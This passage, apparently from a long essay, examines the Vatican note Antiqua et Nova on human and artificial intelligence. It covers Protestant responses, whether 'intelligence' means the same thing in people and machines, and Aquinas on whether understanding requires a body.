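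He is right that the sacraments do not appear in the 35 paragraphs on intelligence. This matters to him because Christians worship with their bodies, gathered in one place, and because a program can write a prayer without praying. A section on the sacraments would have described Christian life more fully, but it would not have helped readers decide whether a program understands the prayers it writes.

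Doyle also has a point about emphasis. This part of the note presents almost everything as an aspect of intelligence. The section on relationships, for example, begins by saying that God made people for communion with one another, and the next sentence turns to how people exercise their intelligence in relationships. That is natural in a document about two kinds of intelligence, but someone who reads only this part could conclude that intelligence is what matters most about people.

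*Antiqua et Nova* rejects that conclusion in paragraph 34. It says that a person's worth does not depend on skills, cognitive achievements or success, but on the dignity of being made in God's image. People who cannot exercise their abilities, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering, keep this dignity in full. The dicasteries make this point while warning against valuing people by their work, so they share Doyle's greatest fear.

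Doyle could answer that basing worth on the image of God does not solve the problem. In paragraph 1, *Antiqua et Nova* describes intelligence as an essential aspect of how God made people in his image. If worth depends on the image, and the image depends on intelligence, then worth still seems to depend on intelligence.

The best reply to Doyle is in paragraph 15, where *Antiqua et Nova* says that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature, however well or badly someone uses it. On this view, a person bears the image of God because she is human, and clever people do not bear more of it. Having more of a defining trait need not make something more a member of its category. A giraffe has a longer backbone than a frog but is no more of a vertebrate. So even if intelligence did make us human, Doyle's "logical next step" would not follow.

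The dicasteries' examples leave out the hardest case. An unborn child will probably reason one day, and an unconscious person has usually done so already, but a woman with a profound disability from birth may never reason at all. It is fair to ask in what sense she has the capacity to reason. The dicasteries would presumably answer that reasoning belongs to her human nature and that her condition prevents her from exercising it. That answer protects her completely, but only for people who believe in such a nature.

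Doyle's alternative runs into the same difficulty. Some people with severe dementia can no longer take much part in relationships, and it would be just as cruel to rank them by that. He comes closer to a solution in a later essay, *Anglicanism, The Pope's Encyclical, and Artificial Intelligence*, which does not mention the note but bases dignity on God's call. At the burning bush, God calls Moses by name, and Moses answers, "Here I am." But Doyle describes the image of God as the creature whom God can address "and who can reply", and a man in a coma cannot reply. Doyle could say that the call is enough, even without a reply. Worth would then depend on God's action rather than the person's abilities, which is roughly what the dicasteries say in paragraph 34.

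The remaining charge is therefore a criticism of emphasis, and at least one Catholic shares it. In an article for Missio Dei, Christopher Reilly, who wrote a book on AI and sin, warmly recommends the note. He thinks its most important lesson may be its warning that people who turn to AI for meaning end up worshipping humanity (104–105). But he suggests that Catholics who develop its ideas should avoid treating intelligence as the main feature of human nature, and should say as much about relationships, the happiness of life with God, and the future that Christ's resurrection opens to people. Reilly presents this as advice for later work rather than as a fault in the note, which is probably fairer.

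### Ladders

In his essay on the encyclical, Doyle develops the worry about ranking into an argument about how Christians should answer AI. He criticizes the *analogia entis*, or analogy of being, which the Catholic philosopher Erich Przywara developed most fully in 1932. It holds that creatures resemble God because he gives them their being, though they always differ from him more than they resemble him. Doyle admires the idea but thinks it leads people to imagine creation as a ladder, with human beings near the top because they can reason.

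Doyle says that once Christians picture humans and machines on a ladder, they have to defend their place on it. They look for something people have and machines lack, such as understanding or an inner life, while machines become more capable every year. People who follow the argument come to see the difference as a gap that engineers may one day close. Doyle would rather ask whether God has called machines to answer him, and as far as anyone knows, God has not.

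*Antiqua et Nova* is open to this objection where it lists things that AI "cannot currently" do (32), because AI may later be able to do them. The objection has less force against footnote 10, which says that even a perfect performance would not count as thought. Progress in engineering would not undermine Doyle's own question, but that question concerns the machine's standing before God, not whether a program that explains a student's homework understands it.

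Doyle also discusses five other Anglican responses to the encyclical. As he describes them, Michael DeLashmutt is open to welcoming artificial life into fellowship if it ever exists, while Jake Andrews thinks AI looks more demonic than angelic. Bishop George Sumner relates AI to sin, addiction and slavery. Terence Chandra worries that people will hand over to machines the naming, companionship and making that God gives to Adam in Genesis. Cole Hartin argues that a priest should not let a machine write the sermon because a sermon comes out of the life a priest shares with a congregation. Doyle thinks all of them except perhaps Hartin rely too much on what people have or can do.

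### Barlow on measuring people and machines

Barlow reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He is a professor of data science at Mississippi State University with a doctorate in historical theology, and a lifelong member of the Presbyterian Church in America, one of the denominations in which Mobley found no public statement on AI. His main essay on the subject, the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, never names the note and mentions the encyclical only once, approvingly, in a footnote.

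Barlow begins with John Henry, the American railway worker who, in the folk songs, beats a steam drill and dies of the effort. In May 2026 a robotics company held a modern version of the race. Its intern, Aimé Gérard, sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, only 192 more than a humanoid robot, and finished with blisters. Barlow points out that both contests measure people and machines on the same scale, and that the machine will keep improving.

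Barlow calls this mistake "commensurability". He says that technologists make it when they predict that AI will overtake humanity, and that Christians make it when they try desperately to prove that AI doesn't really understand, reason or create. He accepts that a reader who adopts Feser's metaphysics can show that AI lacks human intelligence, and he finds such arguments useful for deflating Silicon Valley's expectations. But he thinks they distract Christians, who already have a better reason to value people, and that a useful robot will persuade the public more than any philosopher can.

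Barlow's better reason for thinking people are special is the image of God, which he understands largely as the job God gives human beings of ruling the earth wisely on his behalf. In his view, they fully become God's image only together, in Christ. For anyone who still wants a difference in nature between people and machines, Barlow points to the incarnation, in which God became a human being and not an angel. Christians have always believed that angels can reason and speak, so their belief that people are special never depended on humans being the only creatures that can reason.

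Because Barlow considers human dignity secure, he feels free to welcome AI. He calls it *imago hominis*, the image of man. People made it out of their own words, trained it to serve them, and now find themselves treating it as a social presence. He even asks whether androids might be a gift from God.

*Antiqua et Nova* partly fits Barlow's description of the mistake. It describes AI's computing abilities as "only a fraction" of the mind's capacities (32), which puts both on one scale. However, the next paragraph calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human grasp of reality. The note bases human dignity on the image of God, as Barlow does, rather than on what AI fails to do.

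Barlow gives Christians a good reason not to base human dignity on whether AI understands, but they have other reasons to ask. If a doctor uses a program to diagnose a patient, the patient may want to know whether it understands her illness or only matches her symptoms to a pattern, which has nothing to do with her own worth. Barlow himself addresses the question in the same essay, writing that the best models reason in ways familiar to people and that AI uses language meaningfully. A Thomist would deny both claims, and they could settle the disagreement only with the kind of argument Barlow calls a distraction.

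### Barlow on the note

Barlow does name the note in another essay, the Theopolis Institute's *Unfinished Theological Work* (2026). He finds six citations of it in Leo's encyclical, on subjects including accountability, work and war. But Leo does not cite it in paragraph 99, where he lists what AI lacks: experience, a body, joy and pain, a conscience, and any understanding of what it produces. Barlow says Leo there "chooses anew to make the mistakes of Antiqua et Nova" about AI's abilities, and doubts that the list will survive further scientific progress.

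Barlow uses the body as an example, writing that to say AI has no body because it has no human body is "to win the debate ...". If only a human body counts, a robot that could feel heat and pressure and avoid damage would still have no body, whatever else engineers added. Barlow compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that he can't be a true Scotsman.

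This is a good warning to anyone who relies on the word "body" alone. It is less fair as a criticism of the dicasteries, who rely in paragraph 31 on a history of bodily experience. Engineers could at least try to find out whether a robot has anything like such a history.

Barlow would like theologians to describe AI as something new instead of only saying what it is not. He points out that they already believe in non-human minds, and that Francis of Assisi addressed the birds as fellow creatures. He wonders whether AI might be something like a son or daughter of humanity. His own view seems to have changed quickly. In May 2025 he told Hardy that AI was "like a shovel or a hammer" and that this was part of the note's philosophy. Thirteen months later he wrote that AI was not on the same scale as "shovels and other brute tools".

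### De Chirico on nature, grace and sin

Leonardo De Chirico, an Italian evangelical theologian, is more concerned with sin than with machines. In Vatican Files' *“Magnifica Humanitas”. The Chart of Roman Catholic Humanism and Its Theological Problems*, he criticises the theology of Pope Leo's encyclical and mentions *Antiqua et Nova* only in a footnote, as an earlier example of a similar analysis. He has few complaints about Leo's practical advice and finds nothing in it radically different from the guidance of UNESCO, the European Union or evangelical groups, including a 2025 paper for the World Evangelical Alliance that lists Mark Graves as an author. He attributes this agreement to common grace, the Protestant doctrine that God gives good gifts, such as skill and moral sense, to believers and unbelievers alike.

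De Chirico objects to how Catholics relate nature and grace. In Catholic theology, nature is what God made human beings to be, with reason and free will. Sin has wounded that nature, but it remains open to grace, God's free help, which heals it and lifts it into God's own life. De Chirico prefers an account in three stages, in which God made people good, sin broke their relationship with him, and Christ restores it through his death on the cross when they repent and believe. He says Catholics think sin has obscured people's sight, whereas he thinks it has blinded them.

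De Chirico finds the Catholic view throughout the encyclical. Leo writes about human limits and weakness where De Chirico expects to read about rebellion against God. Leo also says that a small light keeps shining even in people who dehumanise themselves. De Chirico thinks this turns salvation into renewal from within, when in his view people need new life from outside. He adds that the word "cross" occurs only once, in a quotation, and that Leo never explains that Christ died to atone for sin.

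On the effect of sin, the Buffalo Statement, the Anglican and Orthodox text on which Doyle relies, is closer to the pope than to De Chirico. De Chirico complains that for Leo sin has "only obfuscated but not obliterated" the light in people. The Buffalo Statement describes the image of God in almost the same terms, as "obscured through the Fall, but not obliterated".

De Chirico doesn't apply his criticism to *Antiqua et Nova*, but he could. The note never mentions sin in its 35 paragraphs on intelligence. Paragraph 21 quotes the Second Vatican Council's statement in *Gaudium et spes* that human intelligence can "with genuine certitude attain to reality itself as knowable", but omits the rest of the sentence, which says that sin has partly obscured and weakened this certainty. The note adds that truth irresistibly attracts the mind. De Chirico would surely object that sinners turn away from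 truth.

His theology also affects one of the note's contrasts between people and AI. Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 33 that AI lacks "the openness of the human heart to truth and goodness". If sin has closed the heart to God until Christ renews it, that phrase describes how people should be rather than how most of them are. The dicasteries could reply that people with closed hearts can still open them, but Catholics and evangelicals have disagreed since the Reformation about how far people can do so.

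The criticism does not affect much else in the note's account of reason. The girl on the seesaw understands the lever whether or not she is at peace with God, and evangelicals can explain this by common grace. The distinction between *intellectus* and *ratio* applies to levers and triangles as well as to God. Sin also does not make a person's mind more like a machine, and evangelicals might even cite the need to repent as another difference between people and programs.

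### Evangelicals who approve

Other evangelicals liked the encyclical more, though the three below do not mention the note. Donald Sweeting, a former president of Reformed Theological Seminary in Orlando, does not accept the pope's authority. But in Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*, he calls Leo's distinction between people and AI "a crucial Christian point" and repeats most of the list that Barlow criticises. Like De Chirico, he wishes Leo had spoken more directly about the gospel, but he gives Leo more credit, noting that he traces the renewal of the world to Christ's passion, death and resurrection.

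Don Barger, who directs work on AI for the Southern Baptists' International Mission Board, writes in Mind Matters' *The Pope Just Weighed In On AI* (2026) that his own church had already made some of the same points. In its 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention stated that people have value because they bear God's image, not because of what they contribute to society. The dicasteries took the same position a year and a half later in paragraph 34 of the note. The Baptists reached it without relying on Aquinas, which suggests that Christians can accept the note's account of human worth without accepting its philosophy of mind.

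In *An Evangelical Contribution to Magnifica Humanitias*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, Daniel Trippie (2026) praises Leo for a vision of human life rooted in Scripture. He also encourages Christians not to assume that technology is against God's purposes, since God teaches even the farmer to plough and thresh in Isaiah, and may be guiding unbelieving programmers today. Trippie thinks people are unique because they can commune with God, and argues that AI never will because it is "by definition, artificial". But calling AI artificial does not prove this, because artificial light is still light. Doyle would probably add that communing with God is one more ability, and ask about an old woman whose dementia has left her unable to pray.

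## Whether "intelligence" means the same in people and machines

In paragraph 10 of *Antiqua et nova*, the dicasteries deny that "intelligence" applies in the same way to people and machines. They treat artificial intelligence more as an imitation of intelligence than as a kind of intelligence, but they are less clear about what the word means when applied to a machine.

### Three ways to share a word

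Medieval philosophers addressed problems like this by dividing words into univocal, equivocal and analogical ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*.

A univocal word always has the same meaning. Aquinas, in *On the Principles of Nature*, gives the example of "animal", which means a living thing with senses whether we apply it to a man or a donkey. An equivocal word has unrelated meanings. "Dog" can mean a star or an animal that barks.

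An analogical word has different but related meanings. Aquinas's usual example is "healthy". An animal is healthy when its body is in good order. In Thomistica's *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he says we also call medicine healthy because it produces health, food because it preserves health, and urine because it is a sign of health. All these uses refer to the health of an animal, and the medicine has no health of its own.

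A word used by analogy can also be true of both things it describes. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas uses "healthy" to explain how people can apply the same words to God and to creatures. He thinks God and a wise grandmother are both really wise, though in very different ways. So calling "intelligence" analogical does not settle whether machines have any.

### Which meaning the note needs

The dicasteries' position requires "intelligence" to apply to machines by analogy, though they never mention analogy in their 35 paragraphs on intelligence. They clearly reject a single meaning for people and machines, but they treat the two meanings as related when they write that AI imitates some outputs of human intelligence (30) and that its computing abilities are a fraction of the mind's capacities (32). In the kind of analogy they need, the machine is called intelligent without having intelligence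 itself, as medicine is called healthy without having health.

Aquinas's examples offer two candidates. Urine is called healthy because it is a product of the body and a sign of its health. If "intelligent" works the same way, we call a program intelligent, as we do an essay, because intelligent people made it. This fits the dicasteries' description of AI as a product of human intelligence (35). But they also accept that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee (3), whereas an essay can't answer a question its author never considered. A product can also be the same kind of thing as its source, as when people use one lathe to make another.

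The other candidate is the relation between an animal and a picture of it. *examples of analogical predication* (2020) lists "animal", which Aquinas applies to both a real animal and a painted one. A painted horse has a horse's shape but not its life. This fits the dicasteries' statement that AI can simulate aspects of reasoning (32). The comparison fits less well when a program spots pneumonia on an X-ray, because the program is doing part of a doctor's job and a painted horse can't do any of a horse's work.

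The same list contains an analogy that would not suit the dicasteries. We say that the eye sees a tree and the mind sees the point of an argument. The mind has no eyes, but it really does grasp the point. If "intelligence" works like "seeing", a machine might have some ability of its own that does for it what understanding does for us. The dicasteries need to rule this out, but their footnotes on terminology do not do so consistently. In footnote 7 they treat their terms for AI's processes as figurative, as when we call a stubborn man a mule, but in footnote 12 they allow that a machine "thinks" in the sense of calculating, which sounds like a narrow kind of thinking that the machine really does.

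The reason Antiqua et Nova gives for rejecting a single meaning is also weaker than it looks. The note says that the usual assumption does not capture the "full scope" of the concept (10), then describes how much human intelligence includes. But "animal" doesn't capture the full scope of a person either, since people can write letters and tell jokes and donkeys can't, yet the word has one meaning for both. To show that "intelligence" has two meanings, the note needs two definitions, and it does give them. It says that intelligence in people is a faculty of the whole person, while AI researchers understand it functionally. The claim about AI researchers is easier to check.

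### What AI researchers mean

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), sort definitions of AI by asking two things. Should the machine think well, or only act well? And is the standard a human being, or an ideal of rationality? This gives four definitions. Suppose four researchers each build a program for the seesaw problem:

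- A researcher who wants a machine that *acts humanly* is satisfied if nobody can tell its answers from the girl's, as in the Turing test.
- A researcher who wants it to *think humanly* also checks whether it gets there by the steps she takes, slips included. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, compared the steps of one of their early programs with those of people solving the same problems.
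- A researcher who wants it to *think rationally* has it deduce the answer from the law of the lever by valid logic.
- A researcher who wants it to *act rationally* has it balance the plank as well as anything could with the information available. Russell and Norvig build their own book around this definition.

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 11 that people in AI judge a system by its responses, however it generates them. That is true of the two definitions about acting but not of the two about thinking. A researcher who wanted a program to think as people do would reject one that reached the right answer in a way people don't. The note's description therefore fits about half of the definitions, though probably the half that matters more today, since companies sell AI for what it does. The note also acknowledges in paragraph 8 that definitions vary.

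Antiqua et Nova uses the word "functional" for two different views without distinguishing them. A behaviourist thinks only outward responses matter. A functionalist, as philosophers usually use the term, thinks the inner steps matter too, but that neurons and chips could carry them out equally well. Paragraph 11 is an objection to behaviourism, while footnote 10 is about functionalism. A functionalist can accept the whole objection to the Turing test and still say that a machine with the right inner steps would think.

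Russell and Norvig's preferred definition need not conflict with the note. An engineer can aim to build a program that acts rationally without believing that it understands anything, and the dicasteries accept "artificial intelligence" as a technical term. The conflict begins when someone claims that human intelligence is also just performance.

### The case for one meaning

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) come close to saying that in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February. The four academics, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that AI already has general intelligence. They were answering doubts about AGI in general.

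They start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which they explain in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in those domains. A chess program has depth but no breadth. They say that no sharp line marks how much is enough, but that it helps to consider clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

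Erika Johnson, writing about the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is the ability to hold an adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study by other researchers at the university's San Diego campus, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The second, expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say the leading models had already reached the first two tiers.

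Chen and colleagues' best argument for a single meaning is that we should judge machines as we judge one another. When a new coworker explains a difficult contract clearly, we credit her with intelligence without looking inside her head. In passages that appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they ask for the same treatment for machines. They also argue against holding machines to standards that nobody applies to people. People have false memories and still count as intelligent, and a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. If this is right, engineers adopted the ordinary sense of "intelligence" rather than inventing a special functional one, and it is the dicasteries that have stretched the word by including love and delight.

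However, the way we detect something need not tell us what it is. A doctor may judge a patient's health from a urine sample without thinking that health is a property of urine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the comments at Daily Nous that when a colleague behaves as we do, the cause is probably similar, because we already know that she has a brain like ours and grew up among people. He compares this to judging whether the fruit in a grocery store is real. A glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that people have been making convincing fakes. This weakens the appeal to equal treatment, because the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

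Another reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The terms are easy to confuse, but a company might use "AGI" for any system that can do most paid work, while the concept of intelligence long predates commercial interest in it.

### Feser's three objections

Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of breaking three of logicians' rules for definitions, starting with the rule against circularity. He argues that if "cognitive" tasks are the ones that need intelligence, the informal definition means only that an intelligent system can do what takes intelligence. He is right about that sentence alone, but the list of domains removes the circularity, because one can tell whether a system solves equations or translates a poem without first deciding whether it is intelligent. People often identify things by clear examples, as miners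 did with gold long before chemists could say what it was. The list still leaves hard cases open, because it doesn't explain what equations and poems have in common.

Feser also says the definition is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to tell gold from pyrite, or fool's gold. In the same way, Feser argues, a definition that covers both intelligence and its imitation can't show whether AI is intelligent or only imitates intelligence.

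Maudlin gives the best support for this with an imagined machine that contains only a list of every possible conversation up to some length, with a good reply beside each. It would pass any typed test of that length by looking up the answer, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. So a machine could, at least in principle, do the tasks without intelligence. That is a serious problem for a behaviourist, and for Chen and colleagues whenever they rely on behaviour alone, but a functionalist can reply that looking things up is the wrong kind of inner step.

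The list does not show that real AI is an imitation, though. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^1477 possible texts of 1,000 characters, while the visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A real machine could not store all the replies, so it has to work most of them out. Maudlin answers that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the list, and cites language models as proof, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

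Pyrite is a less helpful example for Feser than it seems. It is much lighter than gold and shatters under a hammer, whereas gold flattens, so people can tell it from gold by how it behaves. He needs an imitation that would pass every test anyone could devise, and it is less obvious that such a thing would be an imitation. He also goes too far in suggesting that Chen and colleagues have no criterion that would exclude a stone, since a stone can do none of the tasks on their list.

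Feser's last objection is that they name the effects of intelligence and not its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical make-up, but heavy water looks the same and has a different make-up. He thinks skill in mathematics and language is related to intelligence as these features are related to water's make-up. Newborns illustrate his point well. They have no general intelligence by the standard of breadth and depth, whereas the dicasteries hold that the capacity belongs to human nature however well anyone uses it (15).

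But some things, such as clocks, have no hidden essence like water's. A sundial, a grandfather clock and a quartz watch share no inner structure, and all are clocks because they tell the time. If "intelligence" is a word like "clock", then what Feser calls an effect of intelligence is its essence. Chen and colleagues think it is such a word, since they call intelligence "a functional property" that different materials can have. Feser thinks it is more like "water", and the dicasteries plainly agree with him. Feser's definition, in terms of concepts, propositions and reasoning, doesn't settle the question, because a functionalist could accept it and say that machines meet it. To exclude machines, he has to rely on his argument that nothing material can grasp a concept.

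Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed a problem that Feser doesn't raise. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but later treat it as a bias to expect a human ability such as control of movement. They could avoid this by dropping the reference to humans, but then they would need another way to say which tasks count.

### One category or a deep divide

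Two papers by researchers outside theology, neither of which discusses the note, show how people can agree about much of what AI does and still disagree about the word "intelligence".

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao published *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* in March 2026. They compare kinds of intelligence to planets and put human and artificial intelligence in the same category, despite many differences. They warn against giving the human intellect a special status that no machine could share, because people who defend that status may be left with a shrinking list of things that AI can't yet do. Their example is chess, which people treated as a good measure of intelligence until machines beat the masters by searching through moves. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes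 a similar complaint from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that people dismiss a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

That complaint is sometimes fair, but a machine's success can also show people that a test was poor. Before chess programs, people could reasonably think that playing chess brilliantly required being clever in other ways, and the programs showed that it doesn't.

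Klowden and Tao agree with the dicasteries more than their comparison with planets suggests. They describe AI as a natural development of human tools. They also write that present systems don't reach truth by comprehending the physical world, and depend heavily on material people have produced. They expect some AI proofs to be "odorless", meaning correct but without the insight mathematicians look for. They imagine an AI system working on Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. If the system let one of the numbers be zero, it could offer 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ as a counterexample. A proof checker would accept every step even though the system had missed what Fermat meant, a mistake a careless student might also make.

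The word "planet" is univocal, meaning the same for the Earth and Jupiter despite their differences, so Klowden and Tao seem to favour a single meaning for "intelligence" too. But they don't give criteria for what counts as an intelligence, like those astronomers have for planets.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, stress the differences instead. They divide human judgement into seven stages, compare each with what a language model does, and find a difference, or "fault line", at every stage. Most of these differences closely resemble ones described in the note.

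| Fault line | People | Language models | Nearest point in *Antiqua et nova* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive and from other people | Start from text | AI learns from recorded human experience (31) |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Cut text into small chunks | People grasp a message's meaning as well as its form (footnote 40) |
| Experience | Draw on memories and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations | A personal history shapes human intelligence (31–32) |
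| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | AI pursues goals that people assign (45) |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations | People ask why things are as they are (21) |
| Metacognition | Notice their own doubt and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer | None in the 35 paragraphs on intelligence |
| Value | Judge by what they care about and live with the results | Predict likely words | Only a human being is truly a moral agent (39) |

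They think the divide is deep mainly because of how a model writes. It takes the text so far, gives every possible next chunk a probability, picks one and repeats. They compare this to a random walk through a network of linked words, with nothing to steer it towards truth. This description of the output is accurate, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. To give "half a metre" a high probability at the end of the seesaw problem, a model has to do some computation, which might or might not include a representation of how a lever works.

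The two camps' disagreement about world models is about more than the meaning of a word. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models have no causal model of the world, and cite studies in which performance fell sharply on unfamiliar hypothetical cases. Chen and colleagues say that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen if things were different, for example that a glass that smashed on tiles would probably have survived a fall onto carpet. Researchers can test how well a system handles new cases like this one, but they would still have to agree on how well it must do to count as having a world model.

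Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw nearly the same line as the dicasteries, but they don't argue over the word "intelligence". They conclude that the important divide is between those who form beliefs and can answer for them and systems that only appear to do so, rather than between intelligent and unintelligent systems.

### Words and facts

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing disputes like this by banning the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Without "intelligence", Chen and colleagues and the dicasteries could agree that AI does a wide range of tasks at an expert level, and that it acquired its abilities very differently from the way a child does. Whether to call that intelligence is then partly a choice, like whether to say that a submarine swims. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking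 without expecting to be contradicted, but such a change in how people talk would not show that machines think.

Other disagreements remain even if the word "intelligence" is banned. Whether a model works out causes or only reproduces patterns of words is a question of fact that experiments can help to answer. Whether the words mean anything to the model is also a question of fact, though nobody has found an agreed way to test it. And if Feser is right that no material thing can grasp what a triangle is, then no machine can grasp it, even if people agree to call the machine intelligent.

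Antiqua et Nova also claims that the way people use the word "intelligence" affects how they value one another (12, 34). Psychologists could test this, for instance by checking whether people who readily call a chatbot intelligent are also quicker to judge a disabled colleague by his output.

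## Whether understanding requires a living body

People who defend *Antiqua et nova* by appealing to the body often run three claims together:

- Human beings normally come to understand things through their bodies.
- Nothing without a body can understand anything.
- Nothing that learns only from recorded data can understand anything.

One can hold any of these views without the others. People might need bodies to understand while other beings don't, just as fish need gills and whales don't. A robot that learned by lifting and dropping things would have a body of some sort and wouldn't depend on recordings, so anyone who denied that it could understand would need a further argument.

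*Antiqua et Nova* makes the claim about human beings in paragraphs 16–17, where it uses careful wording, referring to the human spirit's "normal mode of knowledge". It never says that all understanding requires a body. It comes closest in paragraph 31, but there AI's lack of a body explains only how AI learns, not whether it understands.

Antiqua et Nova comes closer to the claim about recorded data in paragraph 33, where it says that no device "working solely with data" can measure up to what people live through, but this only compares AI with people. In paragraph 32 it says that AI cannot offer "this fullness of understanding", which leaves room for a partial understanding. A student who has only read about Japan understands it less fully than someone who grew up there, but she still understands something about it. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself support the flat statement in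 paragraph 12 that AI cannot think.

### Angels

Catholics can hardly say that understanding requires a body, because they believe in angels, which understand without one. Aquinas explains why angels need no bodies in the *Summa* article *Whether the angels have bodies naturally united to them?* (CCEL). He says that some animals have wings and others don't, because wings are not part of what it is to be an animal. In the same way, understanding is not something a body does, so having a body is not part of what it is to have an intellect. People have bodies because the human soul starts out without knowledge and has to get it from things it can sense.

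Aquinas then argues that wherever a kind of thing has an imperfect member, it must also have a perfect one, so there must be intellects that don't learn from the senses. Few philosophers today would accept that inference. Every runner in a race may have a flawed stride even if no flawless runner exists. But Catholics believe in angels because of Scripture, and the comparison with wings doesn't depend on this inference.

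Aquinas even ranks minds without bodies above ours, writing that such an intellect "is more perfect than one which is united to a body". The note's defenders treat experiencing illness, embraces and sunsets as an advantage people have over machines, but Aquinas thinks the body is good for us because our intellects are weak.

Aquinas holds that angels do not learn what a stone is by looking at stones. God gives them, along with their nature, the *species* of things, the likenesses by which a mind knows them. One objector asks how an angel could have universal ideas without abstracting them from particular things. Aquinas replies that it is "accidental to the universal to be abstracted from particulars". A schoolgirl gets the concept of a triangle by abstraction, but a mind could have the concept without having abstracted it. On this account, the fact that a language model has never seen a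 triangle is not enough to show that it lacks the concept. One also has to ask whether the concept could have come from somewhere else.

An essay published in Public Discourse on 28 December 2024, a month before the note, uses angels to think about AI. Its author had been teaching a seminar on Aquinas's angels and the philosophy of AI, and was sceptical about AI but worried that this might be a prejudice in favour of creatures like ourselves. Thinking about angels helps correct that prejudice, because a theory of intelligence that covers them can't require a body. The essay proposes two marks of a mind, both kinds of freedom from material limits: an intellect that can grasp what horses are, beyond the particular horses it meets, and a will that sets its own purposes. According to the essay, language models have neither, since they only recombine people's descriptions of the world and have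 no purposes of their own.

Neither mark mentions a body, so this case fits better than the usual defence of the note with a belief in angels, who have no bodies. But it depends on the claim that a model grasps nothing, which the author mostly asserts without showing. The essay compares a model's output to an echo in a cave, where the rocks are not speaking. An echo only repeats what somebody shouted, though, while a model can answer a question that nobody has asked before.

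One of the essay's examples counts against its argument. The essay reports that Aquinas thought angels don't really speak, because speech requires a body. When Gabriel tells Mary not to be afraid, he only produces sounds like speech, which the essay likens to what a chatbot does. But Gabriel understands his message. If imitation speech can come with understanding, calling a chatbot's words an imitation doesn't show that the chatbot lacks understanding.

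Still, the example of angels shows only that a mind can exist without a body, which gives little support to the claim that a data centre can be a mind. A machine, unlike an immaterial angel, consists entirely of matter, and Graves even counts its hardware as a body.

### Souls after death

Catholics also believe that the soul outlives the body and waits for the resurrection. They ask dead saints to pray for them, which would make little sense if the dead understood nothing. In New Advent's *The knowledge of the separated soul*, Aquinas sees a dilemma in how such a soul could understand. In this life, people understand only by turning to phantasms, or mental images. If the soul needs these images by nature, a dead person should understand nothing. If it doesn't need them, the body was only a hindrance, and God had no good reason to join the two.

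Aquinas answers that how a thing acts depends on how it exists. A soul in a body understands through images, and a soul apart from its body understands through species that it receives from God's light, as angels do. But human souls do this poorly, because an angel's ideas are very broad and a weaker mind gets only "general and confused" knowledge from them. Aquinas compares people who can't follow a general explanation until somebody takes them through it in detail. A pupil, for example, might understand the law of the lever only vaguely until the teacher demonstrates it with a plank.

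Aquinas also says, however, that whatever the intellect itself has learned stays with the soul after death, and that a soul still knows particular people to whom it has ties. His example is the rich man in Jesus's parable, who, in hell, remembers his five brothers. So the girl who understood the seesaw at ten would still understand it after her death. For Aquinas, she gained the knowledge through bodily experience and needs her body to use it while she lives, but the knowledge can survive without the body. His account therefore doesn't support defenders of the note who want bodily experience to be part of understanding.

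Scholars disagree about how well Aquinas thought a soul separated from its body could know things. According to *Aquinas on separated souls natural cognition*, Anton Pegis argued that Aquinas first expected such a soul to function perfectly and later changed his mind, while John Wippel saw no radical change. On both readings, Aquinas thought the soul could understand something without a body.

The dicasteries quote this part of the *Summa* in footnote 28. Their ellipsis leaves out the clause in which Aquinas says that understanding without phantasms (sensory images) is not natural to the soul. That clause would have supported them better than the words they kept. They also stop before his conclusion that the soul can exist apart from the body and "understand in another way". This omission doesn't mislead anyone, because the note uses the word "normal", but a defender who drops that word contradicts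 the article the note cites.

### Minds that have to learn

A defender can repair the argument by asking how a mind comes by its knowledge. Aquinas describes two ways. God gives angels and separated souls their ideas directly, and living people get theirs from things, through the senses. A language model seems to have neither source. The repaired argument might run like this:

1. A created mind either receives its ideas of things from God or has to learn them from things through the senses.
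2. Only a living body has senses.
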